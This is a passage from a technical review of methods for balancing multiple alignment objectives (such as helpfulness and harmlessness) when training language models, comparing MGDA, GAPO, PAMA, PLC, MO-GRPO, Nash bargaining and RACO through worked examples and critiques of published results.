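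The paper's significance tests give a second way to judge the gaps, although they compare each method only with the starting model. On Gemma, a gain of 1.4 points in helpfulness was not significant, but a gain of 1.7 was. On Qwen, the threshold for significance in honesty was between 1.0 and 1.5 points. By that standard, the 1.1-point gap in honesty between the two MGDA variants is borderline at best, and the other gaps between them are far too small to distinguish from noise. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

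MGDA-Decoupled beats equal weights in all eight comparisons. However, GPT-4o judged the same answers four times on criteria that tend to agree, so the eight comparisons are closer to two independent ones, which makes luck harder to rule out.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues give several reasons why the methods might differ so little here. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, the four objectives overlap (honesty and truthfulness especially), and the DPO loss pulls every objective towards the same reference model. They expect larger differences where objectives are fundamentally opposed, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

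### Runs that stop short of the front

Li and colleagues tested such a pair by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. They used one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before solving MGDA's minimum-norm problem. Setting p = 1 gives the unit-length rule. Setting p = 2 makes long gradients short, and the objectives then improve in proportion to the squares of their gradients' original lengths. The table gives average rewards on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the only dataset used in training, and from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

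| Method | Helpful, PKU | Harmless, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
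| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

The two single-reward runs show how strongly the objectives conflict, as the harmlessness-only model refused most prompts. Both versions of GAPO dominate plain MGDA on both datasets, so MGDA did not reach the front, and a different trade-off between the objectives can't explain its lower scores. Li and colleagues attribute them to MGDA's bias towards the objective with the smallest gradient, an objective that may already be close to its best value. Noisy minibatches and using only last-layer gradients could also contribute. With p = 1, GAPO's margin over MGDA on PKU-SafeRLHF is almost entirely in harmlessness, as helpfulness differs by only 0.14.

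The table also includes a dynamic reward weighting method, which changes the weights on the rewards during training without comparing their gradients. This method, Fast RL (Fair and Stable Reward Reinforcement Learning), starts with a weight of one half on each reward and then updates both. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as GroupDRO applied to rewards, with the worst-performing objective gaining weight. Which objective counts as worst depends on the zero point and spread of each reward model's scores, so these arbitrary choices affect the trade-off. Neither Fast RL nor MGDA dominates the other on PKU-SafeRLHF, but GAPO with either exponent dominates Fast RL on both datasets.

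Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, barely changed harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the limit, so the weight on harmlessness fell quickly. Such a constraint builds in a trade-off, because it gives no credit for reducing harm below the limit.

Some methods work on individual tokens instead of whole gradients. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose one called PAMA. In PPO, each token has an advantage for each objective, which estimates how much better the answer will turn out with that token than the model would do on average. PAMA first sets negative advantages to zero. For each token it then chooses weights c₁, …, cₘ, none negative and summing to one, that minimise

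(c₁A₁ + … + cₘAₘ)²

where Aᵢ is the advantage for objective i. None of the advantages is negative any more, so the minimum puts all the weight on the smallest one. A token with advantages of 3 and 0.2 gets a training signal of 0.2. If they are 3 and −0.1, the signal is zero.

PAMA therefore makes a token more likely only if doing so helps every objective. When it does, the smallest advantage sets the size of the update, and it will often belong to the objective whose reward model uses the smallest scale. PAMA needs little compute because it compares a few numbers per token, whereas MGDA compares gradients with billions of entries. He and Maghsudi used PAMA to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

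PAMA also comes with a theorem that it converges to a Pareto-stationary point. A small example shows that choosing the weights token by token does not guarantee this. Suppose a model answers a request in three ways with equal probability. A full answer earns 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal earns 0 and 3, and a vague reply earns 1 and 1. The average is 4/3 on each objective. Every response is below average on at least one objective, so its smallest advantage is zero and PAMA stops. But moving a little probability from the vague reply equally to the other two raises both averages, which reach 1.5 if the vague reply disappears.

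PAMA's weights differ for each answer. Here all the weight is on harmlessness for the full answer and on helpfulness for the refusal. The point is not Pareto stationary, because no single set of weights cancels the full gradients, even if we compute them after setting negative advantages to zero. This problem doesn't appear in He and Maghsudi's proof because the proof omits the average over tokens and treats the model's output as a single probability. The proof's lower bound on progress is also zero for whichever objective has the smallest advantage.

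PAMA can still work well in practice. In one test, He and Maghsudi trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 to write film reviews that were positive and long. Over eight runs, PAMA averaged 2.32 on sentiment and 1.42 on length, where the maximum for length was 1.5. A fixed weighted sum scored 1.62 and 1.23, so it ended well short of the front. A baseline called MGDA-UB scored 1.47 and 1.19. This is weak evidence about MGDA, because the baseline sets its weights from each token's advantages, much as PAMA does but without removing the negative ones.

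Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that weighted sums and MGDA often stop at a poor compromise because they won't let one objective get worse for a while so that the others can gain. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), takes stated weights but does not always apply them in full. When a token has a negative advantage for one objective, PLC adds up the other objectives' weighted advantages to get a surplus S. If S is positive, it multiplies the negative advantage by

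2σ(−S/τ)

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a constant. The factor is 1 when there is no surplus and approaches 0 as the surplus grows.

With two objectives, the surplus is the other objective's advantage. Suppose the weights are equal, τ = 0.05, and a token has an advantage of 0.3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. An ordinary weighted sum gives −0.85, which makes the token less likely. PLC shrinks the harmlessness term to almost nothing and gives about +0.15, which makes the token more likely. PAMA would give zero. In the three-answer example, PLC raises the probability of the full answer and the refusal and lowers that of the vague reply, so it moves away from the point where PAMA stops.

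The paper's theoretical case for PLC is weaker than this example suggests. Tan and colleagues define a "risk-averse equilibrium" as a Pareto-stationary point where the other objectives could still gain considerably if one got worse. But whenever the weighted gradients cancel, the others can gain at a rate equal to the sacrificed objective's weight times the length of its gradient. This rate is positive at every ordinary trade-off, and it equals 1 at x = 0 in the two-parameter example, even though that point is Pareto optimal. The better equilibrium that PLC should reach requires the rate to be close to zero for every objective, and no point in the example satisfies that. The definition therefore does not distinguish a trap from a genuine conflict between objectives.

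The experiments are more favourable. When Tan and colleagues removed the discount from PLC, leaving something close to a plain weighted sum, rewards levelled off lower. They also varied the stated weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured hypervolume, which is the area of outcomes that a set of points dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, PLC's hypervolume was about 32 per cent larger than that of Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target scores into the prompt. So at least some of the competing models were off the Pareto front.

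### Different trade-offs from the same rewards

The largest differences in trade-off come from the order in which a method adds and rescales rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. With several rewards, it adds them up for each answer, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, standardising each reward within the group and then adding the results. Both methods give every reward a coefficient of one, but GRPO applies it to the raw reward and MO-GRPO to the standardised reward.

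If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO's training signal has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. In MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues prove that with K uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with MO-GRPO's training signal. Multiplying a reward by ten then doesn't change the signal, which removes one accidental way of setting a trade-off.

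MO-GRPO still has a built-in trade-off between rewards. It divides each reward by its standard deviation among the sampled answers, so the relative weights of the original rewards change from prompt to prompt. When every answer is about equally harmless, trivial differences in the harmlessness score would count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the methods on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards: BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters and also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, none of the three methods dominated another. The first rows below give the scores, alongside a comparison from He and Maghsudi that the next paragraphs discuss.

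| Experiment | Method | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Llama-3.2 3B | GRPO | Accuracy 0.60 | Readability 0.90 |
| Translation, Llama-3.2 3B | Dr. GRPO | Accuracy 0.63 | Readability 0.77 |
| Translation, Llama-3.2 3B | MO-GRPO | Accuracy 0.66 | Readability 0.69 |
| Assistant, LLaMA-2 7B | PAMA | Harmlessness 0.44 | Length 3.14 |
| Assistant, LLaMA-2 7B | Weighted sum | Harmlessness −0.13 | Length 5.35 |
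| Assistant, LLaMA-2 7B | MGDA-UB | Harmlessness −0.28 | Length 9.08 |

The starting Llama model scored 0.65 on accuracy and 0.67 on readability. MO-GRPO improved both slightly, whereas GRPO gained 0.23 in readability and lost 0.05 in accuracy. In one example, the GRPO model had stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the English sentence in English, which earned 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A model can be non-dominated on the training rewards and still be useless as a translator. GPT-4o-mini, which supplied neither reward, preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the starting model's 68.8 per cent of the time, but preferred GRPO's only 35.6 per cent of the time. The rewards were poor measures of translation quality, and a judge with a broader criterion clearly ranked MO-GRPO higher even though neither model beat the other on both rewards.

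The pattern varied by model. With Sarashina, a Japanese language model, MO-GRPO scored 0.69 and 0.76 and beat Dr. GRPO on both measures (0.67 and 0.73). GRPO offered the only alternative trade-off, at 0.62 and 0.86.

He and Maghsudi present their LLaMA-2 experiment as a success for PAMA on both objectives, but their test scores show a trade-off. PAMA has the highest harmlessness score and the shortest answers. The length reward gives one point per 140 characters, so the average rewards correspond to about 440 characters for PAMA, 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA-UB. This reward could reach 29 points, which may be why the other methods produced longer answers. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be chance, though the gaps are far larger than those on UltraFeedback.

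In Li and colleagues' experiment, GAPO is more helpful with exponent p = 2 and more harmless with p = 1, on both datasets. The average of the two rewards doesn't settle which version is better, because it is higher for p = 1 on PKU-SafeRLHF and very slightly higher for p = 2 on HH-RLHF. The exponent also changes the stopping point in the two-parameter example. Starting from (0.6, 1), the rule with p = 2 lowers both losses by the same percentage and stops at x = 0.27, while the rule with p = 1 stops at x = 0.40.

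When GPT-4o judged the answers, the trade-off disappeared and p = 1 was clearly better overall. That evaluation used only 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness, so a win rate near one half has a margin of error of roughly 9 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The reward scores cover many more prompts, but they come from the same reward models used in training. Neither evaluation settles whether the two exponents lead to different points on the Pareto front.

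A similar disagreement appears in the main comparison by Tan and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models gave GAPO 1.72 on helpfulness and −0.33 on harmlessness, and gave Rewards-in-Context 1.42 and −0.10, so neither method dominates. Given the spread of scores in the table, gaps of this size would exceed sampling error on a test set of more than about 300 prompts. But an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated GAPO higher on both helpfulness (5.18 to 4.41) and harmlessness (8.87 to 8.56). With a 1-billion-parameter model, Rewards-in-Context led GAPO on the two rewards by 0.05 and 0.01, differences too small to interpret. The judge again preferred GAPO on both objectives.

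The table labels helpfulness R0 and harmlessness R1, but the model listed as trained on R0 alone scores −0.35 on helpfulness and 1.12 on harmlessness, while the model listed for R1 scores 1.91 and −1.23. The 1-billion-parameter models show the same reversal, so the two labels are almost certainly swapped. Several averages also don't match their columns. For example, PLC's rewards of 1.93 and 0.18 average 1.06, but the table gives 0.89. If we swap the labels, PLC slightly outscores the helpfulness-only model on helpfulness, 1.93 to 1.91, and is far ahead on harmlessness. The single-objective run therefore doesn't mark the end of the front, and the full range of trade-offs may be wider than the range in the table.

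Tan and colleagues also varied PLC's constant τ in a test with humour and helpfulness as the objectives. At τ = 0.01, the model scored 0.97 on humour and 1.71 on helpfulness. At τ = 0.05, it scored 1.69 on humour and 0.83 on helpfulness. Neither result dominates the other, but the higher score switched from helpfulness to humour. The constant is supposed to control only how sharply PLC discounts a losing objective, yet a developer who tuned it for the highest total score would have changed the trade-off without changing the stated weights.

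## The view that a trade-off chosen by the algorithm is acceptable

A developer who knows that methods stop at different points may still prefer to let the algorithm choose, because setting weights in advance is hard. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warns that even an experienced practitioner may struggle to choose a good weight vector. Searching for one can also take many training runs. With four objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, 84 vectors give every objective some weight, and each needs its own run. *AutoScale* (2025) describes this search as the major open challenge for fixed weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues add that when weights are poorly chosen, training often favours easy objectives and neglects harder ones.

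Ichihara and colleagues give an example of tuning that an algorithm can take over. A small network chose repeatedly among 50 options and received three rewards, each based on the option's underlying value plus random noise. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also partly opposed the first. GRPO, which adds up the raw rewards, learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward first, learned all three without manual rescaling.

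### Fairness between objectives

Vári-Kakas and colleagues also make a moral argument. Training divides a model's limited capacity among competing values, and the datasets that represent those values reflect the annotators' backgrounds and the priorities of the institutions that hired them. A fixed weighting can therefore favour objectives that are easier to optimise, better represented in the data or closer to what the base model already does. They call this "procedural unfairness" and warn that an AI agent built on such a model could repeat the bias from one action to the next. They propose keeping a separate dataset for each objective, combining the gradients in a way that accounts for conflicts, and paying particular attention to the worst-served objective.

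The paper illustrates the problem with four objectives whose gradients roughly agree, such as helpfulness and instruction following, and a fifth, harmlessness, that conflicts with them. Suppose all five gradients have length one, the first four are identical, and the fifth points 120 degrees away from them. The average gradient's inner product with the fifth is (4 × (−0.5) + 1)/5 = −0.2, so a step with equal weights raises the harmlessness loss. MGDA takes the midpoint between the two directions, whose inner product with every gradient is 0.25, so all five losses fall. Adding more copies of the helpfulness objective would not change MGDA's step, but it would make the equal-weights step worse for harmlessness.

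Vári-Kakas and colleagues use separate datasets and repeat examples from the smaller ones so that every objective contributes to every training step. This could help a minority of annotators who care most about harmlessness, because their comparisons would be a small share of a pooled dataset.

However, the procedure is fair among objectives and benefits people only indirectly. The algorithm can protect a minority's concern only after somebody has made it a separate objective. If annotators disagree about what counts as helpful, the majority view still prevails within the helpfulness data. The paper's method, MGDA-Decoupled, also lacks MGDA's guarantee that every loss falls. Its lead over equal weights on the worst-served objective was well within sampling error.

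### Small conflicts and a single model

The choice of method matters less when the objectives mostly agree. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that when a model was trained for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, the first two objectives pushed it in the same direction. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show that conflicts can also disappear when a model has enough capacity. In their analysis, a wide enough linear network reaches the best possible loss on every task at once, so the Pareto front shrinks to a single point. They say the same holds for wide enough non-linear networks.

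Their result concerns multi-task learning, where each task has its own output and the tasks compete only for shared parameters. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, are scored on the same answer. In the hunting question, even a larger model can't both list the animals and decline to list them in one reply.

The algorithm also chooses a trade-off when the objectives conflict only mildly. In the dynamic-weighting experiment, it quickly cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy. The paper attributes this to accuracy being harder to learn and continuing to need training. That explanation is based on learning speed, and a user who wants short answers might reasonably want a different split.

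A model with a fixed trade-off is also easier to test, document and serve than one that accepts a preference vector. The latter needs testing across the whole range of vectors, since a fault may appear only at some settings. But a model trained on weights the developer stated has the same advantages, so these are not a reason to let an algorithm choose the trade-off.

### The bargaining argument

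Game theory offers a more principled defence. In the early 1950s the mathematician John Nash studied how players should divide the gains from an agreement. Each possible agreement gives every player a payoff, and the disagreement point lists what they get if they fail to agree. Nash proposed four conditions, or axioms, for a reasonable solution:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the rest.
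- **Symmetry:** relabelling the players does not change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the players did not choose does not change the outcome.
- **Invariance to affine transformations:** multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement they reach.

If the set of possible payoffs is closed, bounded and convex, and some agreement benefits everyone, exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. It maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point.

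In the two-loss example, take the starting point (0.6, 1) as the disagreement point. The losses there are 1.16 and 3.56, so the product of the gains at a point x on the segment is

(1.16 − (1 − x)²) × (3.56 − (1 + x)²)

Setting the product's derivative to zero gives x³ − 3.36x + 1.2 = 0, so x ≈ 0.37. At this point, L₁ has fallen by 0.77 and L₂ by 1.68. Multiplying either loss by 4 multiplies the product by 4 everywhere, so its maximum stays at the same x.

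The solution is also "proportionally fair", meaning that for any alternative, the percentage changes in the gains add up to zero or less. Moving to x = 0.6, for example, would raise the first gain by 31 per cent and cut the second by 40 per cent.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, brought this idea into training with a method called Nash-MTL. The tasks bargain afresh at every step. An agreement is a small step against some direction d, the disagreement point is to stay put, and task i's payoff is gᵢ·d, the rate at which its loss falls. Maximising the product of these payoffs is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and at the maximum

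d = α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·d)

up to the length of the step. Each gradient's weight is one divided by the progress its task makes, so a task that gains little from the step counts for more. Navon and colleagues consider the first three axioms natural for training and the fourth less so, but they defend it because otherwise a single large gradient can dominate.

With two tasks, Nash-MTL gives the two unit-length gradients equal weight, so in the example it follows the same path as MGDA on unit-length gradients. It stops at x = 0.40, whereas a single bargain over the whole outcome gives 0.37. The results differ because each step of Nash-MTL creates a new disagreement point. Navon and colleagues prove that Nash-MTL approaches a Pareto-stationary point in general and a Pareto-optimal one when the losses are convex, provided the gradients stay linearly independent until it gets there.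 Neither theorem shows that the final point is Nash's solution to the original problem.

On ten simulated robot tasks, the bargaining method, Nash-MTL, succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a shared model with ordinary training and 90 per cent for separate models. It took 40.7 seconds per training episode, against 7.3 for ordinary training, though updating the weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds with 87 per cent success. On the NYU-v2 images, Nash-MTL was best at segmentation and depth estimation but did not dominate every rival, because MGDA had a slightly lower average error on surface orientation (24.9 degrees against 25.3).

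### Several meanings of "balanced"

The main objection to this view is that balance has many reasonable definitions, and they select different points. Someone who wants the objectives to end at the same level might require equal final losses. Someone who cares about progress might require equal falls in loss, as MGDA does. Nash's axioms select the point with the largest product of gains. In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's third axiom with another and obtained a rule that gives every player the same share of the most it could have gained without leaving anyone worse off than at the disagreement point.

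The table shows the results of applying all four methods to the two-loss example from the same starting point. In the last two columns, the developer describes the problem differently. One column multiplies L₂ by 4, and the other lists L₁ twice, as might happen if a developer split helpfulness into two nearly identical objectives.

| Meaning of "balanced" | x | L₁ | L₂ | x with L₂ multiplied by 4 | x with L₁ listed twice |
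|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal final losses | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Equal falls | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Largest product of gains | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.88 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Equal share of the possible gain | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

All four points are Pareto optimal. The first two rules depend on the units in which the developer measures the losses. The product of gains does not depend on the units, but it does depend on how finely the developer divides the objectives. The last rule depends on neither, but like the product of gains, it needs a disagreement point.

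The bargaining solution depends heavily on that disagreement point. If the developer starts from (−0.6, 1), the solution moves from x = 0.37 to x = −0.37. If the disagreement point is instead defined as the loss each objective suffers when training serves only the other, which is 4 for both, the solution is x = 0. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which uses the framework to combine specialised parts of a network, notes that players can strengthen their position by improving their disagreement point. For a language model, that point is normally the starting model. If earlier fine-tuning has made the model very cautious, the harmlessness objective therefore has a bargaining advantage that may be unintended.

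Navon and colleagues themselves say that there is no clear way to select among Pareto-optimal solutions without further assumptions or knowledge of users' preferences. In *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, Wolfert (2026) discusses engineering projects with several stakeholders and argues that Pareto optimality only filters out inferior options and is not a criterion for choosing among the rest. Only people can set goals, he says, so their preferences are the only legitimate basis for the decision.

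Defenders of the algorithm's choice can reply that people often accept a rule without agreeing on what the outcome should be. Two heirs who disagree about the value of the furniture may still agree that one will divide it into two lots and the other will choose first. Similarly, a developer who does not know how much harmlessness is worth can still argue that the units of a loss should not affect the result. The developer can publish that argument for others to criticise.

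This reply is convincing when the developer fixes the rule before seeing the results and can do little to adjust its inputs. DPO partly meets these conditions, because all its losses start at the same value. But researchers usually recommend a method because it scored well on a benchmark, which is a weaker justification than an argument for the idea of fairness behind it.

The symmetry axiom is a larger difficulty because it gives every objective an equal claim, which is itself a value judgement. Few people would give humour and accuracy equal weight in a medical assistant. Bargaining theory can drop the axiom by raising each gain to a power before multiplying, and listing L₁ twice has the same effect as squaring its gain. But someone then has to choose the powers, which become a preference vector once they are rescaled to sum to one. A stated rule can therefore answer the objection that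 the result is arbitrary, but somebody must still decide how much each objective should count.

### The 2022 studies of fixed weights

Two studies from 2022 challenged whether gradient-combining methods were worth using in multi-task learning. One of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), compared several of these methods with simply adding up the losses. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum once it had the standard safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping early or randomly switching off parts of the network during training. On a test with two overlapping digits, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods may have looked better in earlier work partly because they reduce overfitting themselves.

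Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) offered a different explanation in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied the weight on the French loss from 10 to 90 per cent by changing the share of French examples. The resulting models formed a trade-off curve. MGDA, PCGrad and the other methods they tested all ended at points on that curve, so a suitable fixed weighting could match each of them. In most runs, the weights these methods computed barely changed during training.

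The methods also compute a separate gradient for each task, which slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Using that time to train a deeper model with an ordinary weighted sum improved the whole trade-off curve. Xin and colleagues also found that trying only three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so a carelessly tuned baseline could easily make a new method look better.

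When Romanian replaced Chinese as the language paired with French, the algorithms chose poor trade-offs. Romanian had about 600,000 training examples, and French had 41 million. Fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on the test data for both languages together, while the gradient-combining methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Later work qualified these findings. Hu and colleagues proved that in linear models with too little capacity for all the tasks, a weighted sum generally can't reach every Pareto-optimal point and may miss the balanced ones in particular. For example, suppose three tasks share a model that can learn only one direction in the data, and the tasks' targets have correlations of −0.2 with each other. One direction scores 0.36 on every task, and no other direction dominates it. Other directions score 0.6 on any two tasks and 0 on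 the third. Whatever the weights, the two heaviest tasks carry at least two thirds of the total, so the direction that scores 0.6 on those two has a weighted average of at least 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the balanced direction.

This supports the case for algorithms that can reach a compromise directly. But Hu and colleagues also propose keeping the weighted sum and choosing at random among several solutions. Here, picking one of the three two-task directions at random gives an average of 0.40 on every task, better than the balanced direction's 0.36. However, each pick leaves one task with nothing, which may be unacceptable if that task is safety.

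Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, repeated the experimental comparison with newer methods and harder problems. When two tasks were very similar, the specialised methods mostly computed weights near 0.5 and did no better than equal weights. On street scenes with two tasks, the gradients interfered little and there was again no clear difference. A specialised method did better only after the researchers added a third task, and its advantage grew when they raised the number of object classes from 7 to 19. Gama and Grassi still found that fixed weights could be competitive if they were well chosen. Their main score gives each task's percentage gain equal weight, which is the kind of arbitrary choice Xin and colleagues had criticised.

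Even if well-chosen fixed weights match the specialised methods, the choice of method and the trade-off it implies still matter when the methods produce different outcomes. The outcomes are roughly the same when objectives barely conflict, but Xin and colleagues found that the methods reached different points on the same curve. MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French had 90 per cent of the weight in the evaluation, but below it when the languages were weighted equally. A developer who picked either method had in effect picked a set of weights, and could have reached the same point with less computation by setting those weights directly.

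## The view that the developer should state one trade-off

If somebody has to decide how much each objective counts, the developer can do so openly before training and give every user the same model. The trade-off is then a few numbers that other people can read and dispute. A critic can argue that a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness is too low, but has little to argue with if the trade-off resulted from where training started and how a loss was scaled. AI companies already publish rules for how their models should handle such conflicts, so publishing the weights would not be a large change in principle.

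A developer can state a trade-off as weights or as thresholds. Weights set how much of one objective to give up for a gain in another. Thresholds set minimum levels for some objectives, and training then optimizes the rest.

### Weights with a conflict correction

In the two-loss example, weights of 0.8 on L₁ and 0.2 on L₂ lead to x = 0.6 from any starting point, but the result also depends on the scale of each loss. Multiplying L₂ by 4 makes its weight of 0.2 act like 0.8, so the two losses count equally and training stops at x = 0. Published weights therefore mean little unless the developer also publishes how each loss is measured.

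A weighted sum can also neglect the objective with the lower weight, because a step that lowers the total may raise one loss even where another step would lower both. Chen and colleagues, in their work on reward-free alignment, keep the stated weights but correct such steps. Their method, RACO, applies a modified CAGrad to DPO losses. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each objective's DPO loss and form the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ from the stated weights.
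2. Find correction weights p₁, …, pₘ, none negative and summing to one, that minimise G·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = p₁g₁ + … + pₘgₘ. The constant c is at least 0 and below 1.
3. Clip each correction weight at the stated weight, so that pᵢ becomes the smaller of pᵢ and wᵢ.
4. Combine the gradients with the clipped weights, scale the result to length c‖g₀‖, add it to g₀, and move the parameters against the sum.

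Without the third step, this procedure is CAGrad with the developer's weights instead of equal ones. CAGrad's correction favours the objective that gains least, which is often the one the developer ranked low.

At the point (0, 1) in the two-loss example, stated weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with c = 0.8 give correction weights of 0.08 and 0.92. Clipping reduces the second weight to 0.2. The table shows how fast each loss falls under the three possible updates.

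| Update | Direction | Fall in L₁ | Fall in L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient alone | (−1.2, 2) | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| With CAGrad's correction | (0, 3.43) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| With the clipped correction | (−0.47, 3.72) | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Because the corrected updates are longer, the ratio between the decreases in the two losses matters more than their size. The weighted gradient lowers L₁ four times as fast as L₂. CAGrad's correction lowers both losses equally fast, which cancels the developer's preference for L₁ in this step. Clipping restores part of that preference while still lowering L₂ far more than the weighted gradient does.

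### Where RACO stops, and how soon

Chen and colleagues prove that every limit point of RACO (a parameter setting that training keeps coming arbitrarily close to) is a stationary point of the weighted loss, and therefore Pareto stationary. The theorem assumes exact gradients that change smoothly with the parameters, a small enough fixed step size, and c below 1. Under these conditions, the argument for the original CAGrad also applies to the weighted loss, so every step lowers that loss and g₀ must shrink towards zero. The stated weights cancel the gradients where g₀ is zero, so they are implied weights of the final point. MGDA, by contrast, stops wherever any weights cancel the gradients, not only the stated ones.

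The proof uses only the length of the correction, so it also covers the unclipped method. Clipping changes the path training takes and its speed. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, clipping never reduces the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step.

Speed matters because real training runs end before they converge. Chen and colleagues illustrate clipping with two prompts on which two objectives always prefer opposite answers. The stated weights are 0.05 on the first objective and 0.95 on the second. After 100 steps, the loss on the first objective, L₁, was 2.87 with a plain weighted sum, 2.19 with RACO and 1.77 with unclipped CAGrad. All three results lie on the Pareto front to within rounding. In this example, the implied weight on the first objective is e^(−L₁), which gives 0.06 for the weighted sum, 0.11 for RACO and 0.17 for CAGrad. The weighted sum had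 therefore almost reached the stated weight, while RACO was still at about twice that weight.

The correction causes the delay. Once the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the correction opposes g₀, and training moves towards the stated trade-off at 1 − c times the normal speed. Chen and colleagues used c = 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions (60 per cent of normal speed), 0.7 for the equivalent Gemma model (30 per cent) and 0.8 for base models (20 per cent). A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps therefore can't assume that the model's trade-off matches the published weights.

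### RACO on summaries and unsafe requests

The first experiment used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and Chen and colleagues automatically labelled the shorter one as more concise. The two labels differed on 60 per cent of the pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights on quality from 0.2 to 0.8, and compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that takes stated weights.

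On 2,000 held-out pairs, they scored how strongly each model favoured the preferred summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the labels disagree, the scores for quality and conciseness add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. If 60 per cent of the held-out pairs conflict, the two average scores add up to at most 1.4, and their sum can rise only through pairs whose labels agree. RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models, so it must have learned more from those pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also made Llama more concise.

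RACO also did best in a test of quality against faithfulness to the post, in which automatic judges scored new summaries of 2,000 posts. Its lead was largest at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Clipping also made the most difference at lopsided weights and little at equal ones. The constant c had its own small effect on the trade-off. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 slightly improved quality but made the summaries longer.

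Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B for helpfulness and harmlessness on the BeaverTails safety data. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of the two other methods. RACO won all eight comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, with win rates from 53.0 to 76.5 per cent. It won five of eight when the weights were equal, and its lowest win rate was 47.0 per cent.

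The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half, which implies a margin of error of about 11 points. Four of the eight results at a weight of 0.8 and two of the eight at equal weights are clearly better than an even split, and none is clearly worse. These results favour RACO, but less consistently than the summary experiments do.

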